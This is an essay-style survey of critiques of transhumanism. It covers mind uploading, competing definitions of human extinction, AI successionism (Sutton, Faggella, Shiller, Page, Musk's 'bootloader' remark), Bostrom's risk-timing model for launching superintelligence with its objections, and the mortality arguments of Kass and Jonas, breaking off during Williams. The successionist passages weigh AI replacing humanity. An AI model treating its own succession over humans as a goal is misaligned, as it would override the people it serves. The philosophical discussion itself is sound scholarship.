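# Anti-Transhumanist Critiques of Mind Uploading and Superintelligence as a Route to Human Extinction

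## What transhumanists hope for and what "extinction" can mean

Transhumanism is the view that people should be free to use technology to overcome ageing, death and the limits of human abilities. Some of these technologies are familiar, such as prosthetic limbs, drugs that sharpen concentration and genetic tests on embryos. Others do not yet exist. Transhumanists' boldest hope is for posthumans, which are beings descended from humans or built by them, with capacities far beyond those of any present human. A posthuman could be a heavily altered biological person, a human mind running on a computer, or an artificial mind that never had a body.

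Several philosophers, religious thinkers and political writers oppose this hope. They argue that fulfilling it would end humanity, and that holding it already means treating mortal human life as something to discard. Yet the philosopher Émile Torres points out in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* (2025) that many of the loudest campaigners against human extinction are themselves transhumanists. Both sides can be sincere, because "human extinction" has more than one meaning.

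### From Julian Huxley to the AI companies

In *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) traces the word "transhumanism" to the biologist Julian Huxley, who in 1957 wanted a name for the belief that the human species can transcend itself as a whole. Huxley described this as "man remaining man, but transcending himself". In the same essay, in a passage reproduced on the web page *Julian Huxley and Transhumanism*, he looked forward to an existence "as different from ours as ours is from that of Peking man". The two remarks are in tension, because Peking man belonged to *Homo erectus*, a species that is now extinct.

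Later transhumanists drew on hopes about both the body and machines. In the 1960s Robert Ettinger launched cryonics, the practice of freezing the dead in the expectation that future medicine will repair them. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine able to outdo any human at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could build a better machine, which could build a still better one, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good's machine would now be called a superintelligence, an AI that far surpasses the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

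An organised movement took shape in California around *Extropy Magazine*, which Max More and Tom Morrow started in 1988, and the Extropy Institute, which they founded in 1992. Much of the discussion happened on the institute's mailing list. In 1998 Bostrom and David Pearce set up the World Transhumanist Association, partly to make the subject academically respectable and rid it of a reputation for cultishness. Bostrom's history puts the association's membership at about 3,000.

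The ideas reached far more people than that, above all in the technology industry. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) quotes this as one of several such admissions by people racing to build superintelligence. Torres also says that many in the industry expect humanity's future to be digital rather than biological, but supports this with quotations rather than a survey. In a July 2026 article for The Nation, Torres describes a push to digitise the whole world, "including humanity itself".

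Most public worry about superintelligence concerns loss of control, where humans can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems. Researchers hope to prevent this through alignment, which means making an AI pursue the goals its makers or users intend. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, allow that an AI might also be aligned with the values of an institution or of humanity as a whole. But alignment does not meet the objection of transhumanism's critics, because a superintelligence that faithfully helped every person on Earth to give up biology would be well aligned with its users and still bring about the outcome these critics fear.

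### How uploading would work

Mind uploading means copying a brain's structure and activity into a computer, in the hope that the computer will run the same mind. The best-known proposals are "destructive", meaning that the process destroys the brain.

Bostrom describes three steps: scan, reconstruct and emulate. In practice, technicians would first preserve the brain by freezing it or fixing it with chemicals, quickly enough to hold the connections between its neurons in place. In 2018 the start-up Nectome proposed a preservation procedure that it described as "100 percent fatal". The company would pump preservatives through the carotid arteries of terminally ill patients while they were alive and under general anaesthesia.

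Next, a machine would cut the brain into very thin slices, and powerful microscopes would image them automatically. (Bostrom also mentions tiny robots that would take the brain apart as they recorded it.) Software would then trace each nerve fibre from slice to slice and rebuild the wiring diagram. To turn the diagram into a working simulation, engineers would combine it with computational models of how each type of neuron responds to its inputs. Finally, a supercomputer would run the combined model. The resulting mind could control a robot body or live in a virtual world.

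The difficulty of uploading depends heavily on how detailed the copy must be, which nobody knows. The brain has on the order of 100 trillion connections, and some of what matters may be chemistry that a map of them would miss. Anders Sandberg and Bostrom estimated in 2008 that simulating the brain as a network of spiking neurons would take about 10¹⁸ operations per second. Including the detailed electrical behaviour of the cells raised the estimate to 10²², and tracking the random motion of single molecules raised it to 10⁴³. If recent memories consist partly of ongoing electrical activity, a scan of preserved tissue could miss them. Researchers have simulated the nervous systems of a roundworm, a fruit fly and a mouse to varying degrees, but uploading a human was still almost entirely theoretical in mid-2026.

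The alternative is gradual replacement. Surgeons or microscopic machines would swap a single neuron for an artificial device that responds to every signal as the neuron did, so the rest of the brain would carry on as before. They would then replace the other neurons one by one until no living brain tissue remained and a program controlled the body. In the usual account, the patient stays awake throughout and notices nothing. This procedure also destroys the brain, but more slowly than slicing does. As Bostrom notes, transhumanists disagree about whether the person survives either procedure.

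Unlike a biological person, a mind in the form of software could be copied, backed up or edited. Given enough hardware, it could also run much faster than a brain, whose neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second.

### Two senses of human extinction

On Torres's minimal definition, human extinction has occurred if there were instances of "humanity" at one time and none at some later time. This is hard to dispute, but how it applies depends entirely on what "humanity" means.

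On the everyday, biological reading, humanity is *Homo sapiens* and will be extinct when the last member of the species dies. This is human extinction in the narrow sense, and it doesn't depend on what follows. Human extinction in the broad sense is the end of both *Homo sapiens* and every successor that counts as humanity's heir.

Much of the scholarly writing on extinction risk relies on a broad definition. Bostrom has defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", which doesn't specify a species. The phrase goes back to his 2002 account of existential risk, which describes such a risk as one that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* (Torres, 2015) criticized that account, but the review *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) still defines existential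 risk in terms of Earth-originating intelligent life.

The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill defend longtermism, the view that we should be particularly concerned to make the far future go well. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) uses "human" for *Homo sapiens* and for any descendants of at least comparable moral status, "even if they are non-biological". This definition, given in a footnote, matters because their argument depends on how many people the future might hold. They borrow estimates for several scenarios. If civilisation spreads across the Milky Way without digital minds, the estimate is 10³⁶ future lives. With digital minds it is 10⁴⁵, a billion times as many. On those figures, almost everyone in the largest future would be human by the paper's definition but not by a biologist's.

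Suppose uploading works and becomes cheap, and over a century or two every living person freely chooses it. The uploads keep their memories and friendships, still argue about politics, and create new digital minds to raise as children. Eventually the last biological human dies during scanning. On the narrow definition, humanity is now extinct. On the definition that Greaves and MacAskill use, assuming that uploads matter morally as much as we do, humanity is flourishing and has only changed what it is made of. The two sides could agree on every fact about this world and still disagree about whether it contains a human extinction.

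Critch and Krueger consider almost the same case and ask whether humanity would be extinct if human emulations kept running after the last biological human was gone. They leave the question open because they suspect the answer makes little difference to most present work on AI safety, though they grant that it could become important. They also observe that a species might die out willingly in a world that remained habitable, and they suggest that some readers may want to read "human extinction" in their report as shorthand for involuntary extinction. That definition would exclude extinction by voluntary universal uploading.

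The broad definitions also differ from one another. If the uploads behaved just like the people they replaced but felt nothing, they would probably lack the moral status that Greaves and MacAskill require, and this would be an extinction by their definition. Bostrom's definition requires only intelligent life that originated on Earth, so the unfeeling uploads might still satisfy it, if software can count as life. Torres gives a harsher example. If a hostile superintelligence killed everyone, it would itself be intelligent and have originated on Earth, so by the letter of Bostrom's definition "humanity" would live on. This is a fair objection to Bostrom's wording but a weaker one to his considered view, since his account of existential risk also covers the permanent loss of humanity's potential, and he could call such a world a catastrophe on that ground.

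The narrow definition has its own difficulties. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, imagines a virus that removes everyone's ability to reason. *Homo sapiens* would survive, but there would be no more science, art or complex language, and she thinks many people would hesitate to say that humanity had survived. If that is right, we care about what humans can do as well as the species. She accepts that if humanity consists in its capabilities, it could continue without any humans.

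This doesn't settle which definition is correct, and perhaps none is, but it does mean that two people who both say "we must prevent human extinction" may want opposite things. One may hope to preserve *Homo sapiens* while the other is working to replace it, which is why Torres calls their agreement superficial. It also explains a dispute over the term "pro-extinctionism", which ordinarily means the view that it would be better if humanity ceased to exist. Most people associate that view with deep pessimism or radical environmentalism. Torres also applies the term to transhumanists and longtermists who want posthumans to take our place, arguing that *Homo sapiens* would probably not survive in a world that posthumans ran. Many of these people reject the label. Some of them hold a coexistence view, that posthumans should be created and ordinary humans should live on beside them. The label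 better fits those who hold the replacement view, that posthumans should take the place of ordinary humans.

Torres also distinguishes Going Extinct, the process and whatever suffering and early death it involves, from Being Extinct, the condition that follows. Some philosophers think that only the process can be bad, since afterwards there is nobody left to harm. Others, including Derek Parfit, think the far greater loss is all the future lives and achievements that will never come about. If uploading is painless and voluntary and the uploads go on to live well, it is not obvious what anyone has lost, so a critic who still objects has to identify the loss.

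### Three kinds of critic

The critics agree that bringing about posthumans, as transhumanists hope to do, would end humanity in a sense that matters, and that this is a reason to resist it, but they disagree about why.

Some critics argue that a human life has its shape and urgency because it ends, so a being with no prospect of death would have lost something that made our lives worth living. This objection doesn't depend on computers. It applies to any endless life, including that of a biological person whose ageing medicine had stopped.

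A second group appeals to human nature, often on religious grounds. They see a person as a living body of a particular kind, or as a creature with a place in an order that humans did not make. They think re-engineering that creature means abandoning it, even if the result is cleverer and happier. They can accept a good deal of medicine, but they have difficulty saying where healing a human being stops and replacing one begins.

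The political critics, Torres among them, care less about what a human essentially is than about who makes the decision. They see a small, wealthy group, concentrated in the technology industry, pursuing a future for the whole species that most people have never endorsed and many might not survive. In the story of universal uploading, everyone chose freely. Political critics would doubt that this could ever happen, but if it did, much of their objection would lapse, because it depends largely on the lack of consent. A critic who starts from mortality would still have as much reason to object.

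## The case for a posthuman future

People who want a posthuman future disagree about who should live in it. Some hope for transformation, in which they and their children become posthuman by altering their bodies or uploading their minds. Others would accept, or even prefer, succession, in which AIs that were never human inherit the world. Torres (2026) points out in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* that many who hope for transformation reject succession. Either outcome could leave the world without *Homo sapiens*, but the arguments for them differ and partly conflict.

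### Becoming posthuman

The case for transformation begins with death. Dying is usually bad for the person who dies because it takes away good years of life. Almost everyone accepts this when the person is 20, and transhumanists see no reason why it should stop being true at 80 or 800 if the person is healthy and wants to keep living.

Bostrom dramatised the point in *The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant* (2005), in which a dragon that stands for ageing eats thousands of people every day. This has gone on for so long that the kingdom runs trains to deliver the victims, and its moralists explain why being eaten is good for people. The moralists stand for those who say that death gives life its value. Engineers eventually build a missile that kills the dragon, and the king realises with horror that work on it could have started years earlier.

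Advocates of a posthuman future hope for more than a longer life. In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (2008), Bostrom focuses on the capacities to stay healthy and active, to think, and to feel. He calls a being posthuman if at least one of these capacities greatly exceeds what any current human could reach without new technology. He asks the reader to imagine acquiring such capacities gradually. At first you feel stronger and your mind is clearer. Music and conversation become richer, and you would rather play in a jazz band than watch television. By your 170th birthday you understand things that no human brain could, and you are glad of every step. Bostrom thinks that if you judge each step to be an improvement, becoming posthuman could be very good for you.

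Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord also address people who feel that we are fine as we are. Their "reversal test" (2006) is a question for anyone who thinks it would be bad to raise a human capacity, such as intelligence: would it be good to lower it? Most people say no. But then they must believe that the present level is at or near the best possible one, and there is no reason to expect evolution to have put it there. Bostrom and Ord suspect that people who can't explain this coincidence simply prefer whatever already exists. The test challenges a vague dislike of enhancement, but it has less force against someone who can explain the coincidence, for instance by arguing that our relationships and projects are built around the capacities we have now.

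Bostrom admits that we can't picture posthuman goods very well, and compares us to chimpanzees, who can't grasp what humans get from philosophy. The comparison supports being open to goods we can't yet imagine, but it doesn't show that a chimpanzee would be better off being turned into a philosopher, or that we would be better off becoming posthuman.

Individual choice is meant to address some of this. Bostrom defends a right to use these technologies, and he thinks people who decline them could live alongside posthumans. Other enthusiasts talk less about the people who decline. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) quotes an interview in which the investor Peter Thiel hesitated over whether the human race should endure, then answered yes. He then said he hoped for a transformation of people's hearts, minds and entire bodies. The hesitation looks sinister, but it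 may partly reflect the question's ambiguity. Someone who hopes for that much change could sincerely want humanity to survive and still be unsure whether the transformed beings would count as human.

### AI as humanity's heir

Hans Moravec, a roboticist and early advocate of uploading, combined the two ideas. *In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity* (Wright, 2026) traces much of the technology industry's thinking to him. In 1987 Moravec expected a transformation in which human minds would move out of their bodies and into code. But he also predicted machines "in whom we can take pride when they refer to themselves as our descendants". His book *Mind Children* (1988) pictures humans as ageing parents who fade away while their artificial children seek their own fortunes. Parents don't normally see it as a tragedy that their children will outlive them, and Moravec wanted us to feel the same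 about machines.

AI successionism is the view that AI should inherit the world from humanity, even if humans die out. Its best-known scientific supporter is Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, the training of AI by reward. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton argued that humanity has no single government or agreed view of how the world should be run, and that researchers will work out how intelligence operates and won't stop at the human level. He also argued that the most intelligent beings tend to gain resources and power over time. From these premises, he concluded that control will pass to AIs or to humans augmented by AI.

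This is an argument that succession will happen, and someone could consistently accept it and still be dismayed. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes an employee of a major AI lab who takes this position. He expects a superintelligence to rule humanity permanently, an outcome he wouldn't choose but prefers to everyone dying. Sutton's approval of succession needs the further premise that we should see the AIs as our offspring and be proud of having produced them. He admits that people can choose to see them as alien instead.

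The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella calls an AI a "worthy successor" if it is so capable and morally valuable that we would gladly let it, instead of humanity, determine the future of life. A powerful machine with nothing valuable going on inside it would not qualify. Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, says that Faggella thinks we have a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside. Shapiro once believed something similar, but now finds the view misanthropic because it seems to require that humanity be unworthy of preservation.

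In *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), the philosopher Derek Shiller bases a successionist argument on the principle that if we can give future generations a much better world at a comparatively small sacrifice to ourselves, we have a strong moral reason to do it. He supposes that we will be able to create artificial creatures with whatever physical and mental traits we choose, and so give them far better lives than humans have. But the planet's resources are limited, and the artificial creatures could not use whatever our human descendants consumed. Shiller concludes that we should engineer our own extinction and leave the resources to them. His argument doesn't assume that human lives are bad, and it doesn't require killing anyone, because a last generation could have no children.

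Shiller's principle is easiest to accept when "future generations" means our own descendants, whoever they turn out to be. But he needs it to cover beings of another kind who will exist only if we decide to make them, and critics are likely to object to that extension.

Some supporters want only partial replacement. A commenter on the essay *Alignment and succession* uses forests as an analogy, and would happily see a much better forest replace many poorer ones, but not every forest on Earth, because variety is also valuable. This kind of successionism doesn't try to maximise any single quantity and could leave room for humans.

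The most famous successionist may be Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, although the evidence about his views is second-hand. Elon Musk and the physicist Max Tegmark say that Page argued with Musk about AI in 2015 and called him a "speciesist" for favouring humans over digital life. In *Life 3.0* (2017), Tegmark describes Page as believing that digital life is the natural and desirable next stage of cosmic evolution.

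Interest in succession now extends well beyond a few famous people. In Vox's *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, Sigal Samuel describes attending a gathering of successionists that included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Samuel considers the view highly influential. However, attending an event is weak evidence of agreement with its theme, and nobody seems to have counted how many AI researchers hold the view.

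### Musk's "biological bootloader"

Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* recalls that Musk wrote in August 2014, "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence." The rest of the post, on the quotation site Quotewise, calls this "increasingly probable". A boot loader is a small program that loads a computer's operating system at startup and then hands over control. Axios' *Elon Musk* reports that Musk later told an interviewer that humans must merge with machines to overcome the threat from AI.

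On 5 October 2026 Musk returned to the bootloader metaphor more optimistically, writing on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Torres's *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026) collects some of the reactions. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus found the post terrifying and took it to mean that the richest man in the world was ready to replace humans with machines. Dean Ball of OpenAI also read Musk as claiming that we are building a successor species. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) gave a milder account, in which Musk had turned an old warning into a possible success while still warning about the dangers of AI.

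Musk's post doesn't settle the dispute. He named one thing that would count as success, but did not say that humans should disappear or that nothing else matters. In another interview he called himself very pro-human and said he wanted humans to be along for the ride, even though he expected them to end up with less than 1% of all intelligence. That is closer to coexistence than to replacement. Still, Marcus had reason to be alarmed, because humanity could achieve the success Musk described with no humans left alive, and in 2014 Musk had hoped that we were more than that.

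### Bostrom's surgery argument

Superintelligence could kill everyone, so even someone who wants a posthuman future might think it too dangerous a way of getting there. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, answers that going without it is deadly too. About 170,000 people die every day, and without some radical advance in medicine, everyone now alive will eventually die. He argues that building superintelligence is therefore less like playing Russian roulette than like having risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill you.

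For this argument, Bostrom adopts a "person-affecting" perspective, counting only the interests of people who already exist. He also sets aside what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as digital minds with moral status. The argument doesn't depend on uploading, because a superintelligence aligned with human interests could develop medicine to keep human bodies young.

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. He gets this figure by subtracting the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, from a global life expectancy at birth of roughly 73, and rounding. He assumes that superintelligence would lower everyone's yearly risk of death to about 0.07%, the risk for a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country. Someone who faced that risk every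 year would live for 1/0.0007, or around 1,400 years, on average.

Let *p* be the probability that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching raises average life expectancy if

(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40, or *p* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

With a 97% risk that everyone dies and a 3% chance of living another 1,400 years, we would live 42 more years on average, slightly more than the 40 we can expect now.

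The 40-year figure is rough, because people who have reached 30 can expect to live past the average for newborns, but using 45 years instead would still give a threshold of almost 97%. The threshold depends much more on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. Bostrom regards 1,400 years as conservative, since a superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infectious disease. But the figure rests on the strong assumption that a successful launch brings the cure for ageing to everyone straight away.

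### How long to wait

Besides building the technology now or never, developers could delay while researchers make it safer. Bostrom's next model therefore lets the risk fall by a fixed percentage each year, while people continue to die at a rate of 1 in 40 per year.

Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% of its current value each year. Launching immediately would give an average of 700 more years of life. The best time to launch is after about 8.8 years, when the risk is 32% and the average has risen to 774 years. Waiting 50 years would bring the risk below 4%, but by then 71% of the people alive at the start would be dead, and the average would be about 414 years.

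The best moment to launch comes at a 32% risk of catastrophe because the gain and loss from waiting another year are then nearly equal. The extra safety work would lower the risk by about 1.6 percentage points, but 2.5% of people would die during that year, and about two-thirds of them, or 1.7% of the population, would have survived the launch. After that, the loss from waiting is greater than the gain.

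The best wait before launch is longest when safety research progresses at a moderate speed. If the 50% risk fell by only 1% a year, waiting would achieve so little that it would be best to launch immediately. If the risk halved every year, the best wait would be about four years, because the safety work would soon be done.

Bostrom then adds three complications, including discounting, which gives less weight to years further away. At a discount rate of 3% a year, most of a 1,400-year life counts for very little, and a successful launch is worth less than twice as much as an ordinary remaining life, instead of 35 times as much. In the simple choice between now and never, this alone would cut the threshold from 97% to about 44%. Another complication is quality of life, which Bostrom supposes might double after a successful launch.

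Finally, extra years may be worth less to someone who already has many. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or ended it immediately. Bostrom uses a standard formula from health economics in which the value of *x* years is proportional to *x* to the power 0.74. By that formula, 1,400 years are about 14 times as valuable as 40, before any discounting.

His formulas give these results for the same example, a 50% risk that falls by 5% a year. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

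| What the model includes | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Safety progress | 8.8 years | 32% |
| A 3% yearly discount | 15.3 years | 23% |
| Life twice as good after launch | 5.7 years | 37% |
| Diminishing value of extra years | about 9 years | 31% |

The refinements shift the recommended timing by several years in either direction, but the risk at launch never falls below one in five. They will do little to reassure someone who thinks that no generation should take a risk of that size with the whole species.

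A more elaborate model separates the years before a superintelligence is ready from any pause before its full release. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest at the start of the pause, when researchers can examine the real system and use it to help them, and the easy gains to run out after a year or so. He sums up the resulting strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A pause of a few months or a few years is often best, and it can even be worth hurrying through the earlier stage to start it sooner.

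In another version, researchers don't know how risky the system is but can test it. The best policy is then to launch soon if the system keeps passing and hold back if it fails, rather than fix a date in advance. This requires decision-makers who are willing to act on bad results.

Medical progress could change the advice too. If ordinary research were about to cut age-related decline by 90%, people could wait decades for a safer launch, since most would live to see it. Bostrom thinks such a breakthrough is more plausible if superintelligence is still several decades away.

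### Objections to the timing argument

The statistician Olle Häggström, who counts Bostrom among the biggest influences on his thinking about AI, finds the paper reckless. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects to leaving out future people, especially because Bostrom's earlier work did so much to make philosophers take them seriously. Bostrom says plainly that he has restricted the question and that his analysis does not on its own support any policy. Häggström thinks these caveats let Bostrom promote acceleration while still being able to deny it. The suspicion is understandable because the paper ends with a slogan about moving quickly, even if Bostrom introduces it cautiously.

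Häggström also doubts that the models reflect what living people want. He expects that most people, if asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, would not name 95%, 20%, or even 1%, and would think the question mad. He offers no survey, but his point doesn't depend on the exact numbers. People care about their grandchildren's world and whether humanity continues, and a model that counts only their own years and well-being leaves this out. Bostrom does discuss concern for relatives, but only those who already exist. He thinks this concern roughly cancels out, because the old may want delay for the sake of the young, while the young may want speed for the sake of the old.

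Häggström also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a step. A vote would not resolve the conflict Bostrom describes, because the old and the sick have the most to lose from waiting and a healthy majority could outvote them. That risk is a reason to hear their case, but it doesn't give a company the right to decide for everybody.

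Bostrom posted the paper on LessWrong, an online forum used by many people who work on AI risk, and met similar resistance. One commenter pointed to a footnote in which Bostrom lets the probability of doom stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. On that reading, a 97% chance that everyone dies is equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. The second option is arguably better, because it guarantees that humanity continues, yet almost everyone would find it monstrous.

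Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only that, on its assumptions, a launch at any risk below 97% would increase life expectancy, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He built the later models because the simple one ignores so much. He added that killing people by lottery may be morally different from letting technology advance, even where the numbers match. His first point is logically correct, although the heading on the paper's tables of such thresholds, "Acceptable AI-risk", invites the misreading. The commenter answered that the later models face the same objection with a smaller percentage. In the example above, the corresponding deal would kill 32% of humanity.

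The same commenter relaxed the focus on existing people by supposing that they would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. In the basic version of the example, this lengthens the wait from about 9 years to about 22 and halves the risk at launch to 16%. So the case for haste depends heavily on giving future people no weight. Bostrom told his critics that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, and treats it as one of several views that a reasonable person might take into account.

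That restriction also separates his argument from Shiller's. If only existing people count, the excellent lives of artificial successors are no reason to make way for them. Shiller's argument can work if future beings count fully, but then a few decades of delay matter little compared with the risk of losing the entire future. Someone who wants to use both arguments at full strength has to change moral assumptions between them.

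Even within Bostrom's restriction, the argument depends on extra years being worth having. He considers the opposing idea, which he calls the "full cup", that a life of about 70 years is complete and more years add little. He concedes that if this were right, the best launch date would be significantly later, because the young would be risking a full life for a much smaller gain. He suspects that the idea appeals to us because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which the medicine he imagines would remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. Those patients clearly wanted to go on living, but they were asked about one year of life rather than a thousand.

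## The argument that mortality makes human life worth living

Bostrom's timing model treats extra years of healthy life as a benefit, even when each year adds less than the one before. An old line of thought denies this. Its best-known modern defenders are the physician and bioethicist Leon Kass and the philosophers Hans Jonas and Bernard Williams. They argue that a full human life should have an end, or at least that a life without one would not be worth wanting, though none of them thinks it good to die young.

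### Kass on living with a deadline

Kass makes his case in *L'Chaim and Its Limits*, an essay that the religious journal First Things published in 2001. ("L'chaim" is a Jewish toast, "to life".) He sets aside the worries that long lives would disrupt society or that only the rich could afford them. Suppose that everyone could stay healthy and vigorous for as long as they liked. Kass asks whether this would be good for the people who got it, and argues that it would not:

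1. Among the great goods of human life are interest in what we do, seriousness of purpose, beauty and love, and virtue.
2. Each of these depends on our lives having a limit.
3. Conquering ageing and death would remove the limit.
4. Therefore people who had conquered them would lose much of what makes life good, and would be worse off than we are.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which Kass defends separately for each good. On interest, he doubts that professional tennis players would enjoy playing 25% more games, and wonders what someone who had run Microsoft for 25 years would do for another 15. On seriousness, he thinks people who know their time is short have a reason to do something worthwhile with it. He contrasts them with Homer's gods, who have no such reason and drift from one passion to another, watching mortals whose lives have more depth.

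He is less sure about beauty, but suggests that we treasure flowers and sunsets partly because neither they nor we will last. He also doubts that immortal beings could love each other very deeply. Virtue, he argues, can mean giving up your life for something better, either all at once in battle or slowly through years of devotion, and someone who can't die can't do that.

The point about tennis is weak, because a player who tires of tennis can take up something else. The point about seriousness is better, because many people do their best work under a deadline, and most of us have put off a visit or an apology because there seemed to be plenty of time. But Kass himself thinks that a powerful desire to understand needs no deadline and that the best friendships could keep growing indefinitely. He expects such exceptions to be rare, but they are a large part of what Bostrom hopes posthumans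 would enjoy.

Kass also believes that people really long for wisdom, wholeness or God, and that no number of extra years would provide these. That may be true, but a longer life could fail to satisfy our deepest longings and still be better than a shorter one. His argument therefore also depends on his claim that chasing a longer life distracts us from living well. Chasing it probably does distract some people, as chasing money or fame does.

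Bostrom's fable of the dragon-tyrant is partly a reply to Kass. In the story, the king holds a public hearing on whether to build the missile, and his chief adviser for morality opposes it. The adviser declares that "the finitude of human life is a blessing for every individual", which is almost word for word a line from Kass's essay, and adds that human nature finds its noblest fulfilment in the dragon's stomach. The dragon has eaten a small boy's grandmother, who had promised to teach him to bake gingerbread. He shouts that the dragon is bad and that he wants her back, and the crowd sides with him.

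In the moral attached to the story, Bostrom explains why clever people might talk like the adviser. For most of history nobody could do anything about ageing, so making peace with it was sensible. People's expectations adapted until many could no longer see that anything was wrong. He argues that once a cure becomes possible, the same consolation leads to deaths because it discourages people from looking for one.

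This is a reason to distrust the tradition of praising death, since people would probably have praised it whether or not it was good for them. But it doesn't show that Kass is wrong. He admits that few people regard mortality as a blessing, and we still have to judge his claims about seriousness and love on their merits. Also, the dragon is an outside attacker, and the kingdom's people could have much the same hopes and loves without it. Kass thinks mortality is different because it shapes what we care about. The fable assumes, without argument, that he is wrong about this.

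The boy's complaint is harder for Kass to answer. Kass sees no virtue in any particular death, and says he strongly wishes that no more of the people he loves would die. He must therefore hold that each death is a loss and that it is good that everybody dies. These could both be true only if the benefits of a limit outweigh all those losses, and he never compares them.

### Jonas on making room for the young

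In *The Burden and Blessing of Mortality* (1992), a lecture he gave in Amsterdam in 1991, Jonas begins by distinguishing two meanings of "mortal". A mortal creature can die at any moment, and it must die eventually. He calls the constant possibility of death a burden and the certainty of eventual death a blessing.

The burden arises because an organism, unlike a stone, has to keep exchanging matter with its surroundings and dies when it stops, so its existence is always at stake. Jonas speculates that this is how value entered the universe, because only something that can lose its life can hold on to it, and only organisms, as far as he knows, can feel. If he is right, there could be no one to care about anything without vulnerability. But this doesn't explain why a human life should end after about 80 years. Jonas himself points out that some animals, such as sea anemones, don't age.

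His case for the blessing is separate, and it starts with humanity as a whole:

1. Civilisation depends on the constant arrival of people who see the world for the first time.
2. The Earth can support only so many people, so the young need the old to make room for them.
3. If people stopped dying, far fewer newcomers could arrive.
4. Therefore it is good for humanity that each of us eventually dies.

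Jonas borrows the word "natality" from his friend Hannah Arendt for the fact that each of us was born into a world that others already occupied. Newcomers wonder at things their elders have stopped noticing. They ask awkward questions, make foolish mistakes and start where the previous generation finished.

If the population stayed the same size, much longer lives would mean fewer births and a smaller share of young people. The number of births each year in such a population equals the number of people divided by the average lifespan. By this rough calculation, 8 billion people living for 73 years each would have about 110 million births a year, while the same number living for 1,400 years would have fewer than 6 million. People under 20 would make up 1.4% of the population instead of 27%.

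Keeping everyone's body young might not make up for the loss. Kass, who makes a similar argument, thinks experience wears us down. After enough disappointments, little surprises or outrages us, and most people's ambitions shrink even if they stay healthy. He offers this as an observation about life rather than a research finding, and nobody knows how far it would hold for someone whose brain had also stayed young.

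The New Atlantis' *In Whose Image Shall We Die?* suggests that some societies are already trading children for longer lives. It observes that the societies that fight death hardest have the fewest children, and proposes that people who ignore or evade death feel less urgency about having a family. Those societies are also rich, urban and well supplied with contraception, so the pattern is weak evidence that attitudes to death lower birth rates.

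Bostrom answers that societies exist to benefit people, and that people generally benefit from having their lives saved. Once the dragon is dead, he writes, the kingdom's people may have to have children later and less often, find ways to support a larger population, or settle other planets. In the last two suggestions Bostrom denies Jonas's second premise, but in the first he accepts it, along with the loss of newcomers that worries Jonas.

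It also matters that individuals die for humanity's benefit. Suppose that people already lived for 1,400 years, and a government proposed to spread a disease that killed everyone at 80 to keep the culture fresh. Almost everyone would consider this monstrous. Jonas could reply that shortening lives differs from declining to lengthen them, and he insists that we have a duty to fight early death from hunger, disease and war. But a society that could cheaply prevent ageing and decided not to would still need a very good reason.

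Jonas recognises that what is good for humanity may not be good for each person, so he gives a second argument that mortality is also good for the individual. He draws on the Struldbruggs, the immortals in *Gulliver's Travels* who grow ever more decrepit and remember only what they learned in youth and middle age. He thinks their decrepitude makes them an unfair test, but that a healthy immortal would have the same problem with memory, because a brain can hold only so much. Someone who lived indefinitely would either lose the past, and with it a real identity, or live in the past and have no real present. Jonas describes feeling something like this in his own old age, when the art he had grown up with still moved him but contemporary art was foreign to him.

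The choice is probably less stark than this. We forget most of what happens to us, yet we remain recognisably ourselves because we forget gradually and keep the memories we return to. This may well stop working at some length of life, but Jonas gives no reason to think that length is close to 100 years rather than 500.

### Williams on running out of reasons to live

*The Makropulos Case* (1973) takes its title from a play by Karel Čapek. The play's heroine, whom Williams calls EM, drank an elixir of life that her father, a court physician, was testing. In Williams's telling, she has been 42 for 300 years. She finds everything joyless, and singing and silence are the same to her. She refuses to take the elixir again, and dies.

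Williams thinks that any of us would end up like EM. Many of our desires merely take it for granted that we will be alive. You want food and painkillers if you are going to be around, but wanting them doesn't give you a reason to be around. A "categorical" desire does, such as the desire to see your daughter grow up or to finish writing a book. With this distinction, the argument runs:

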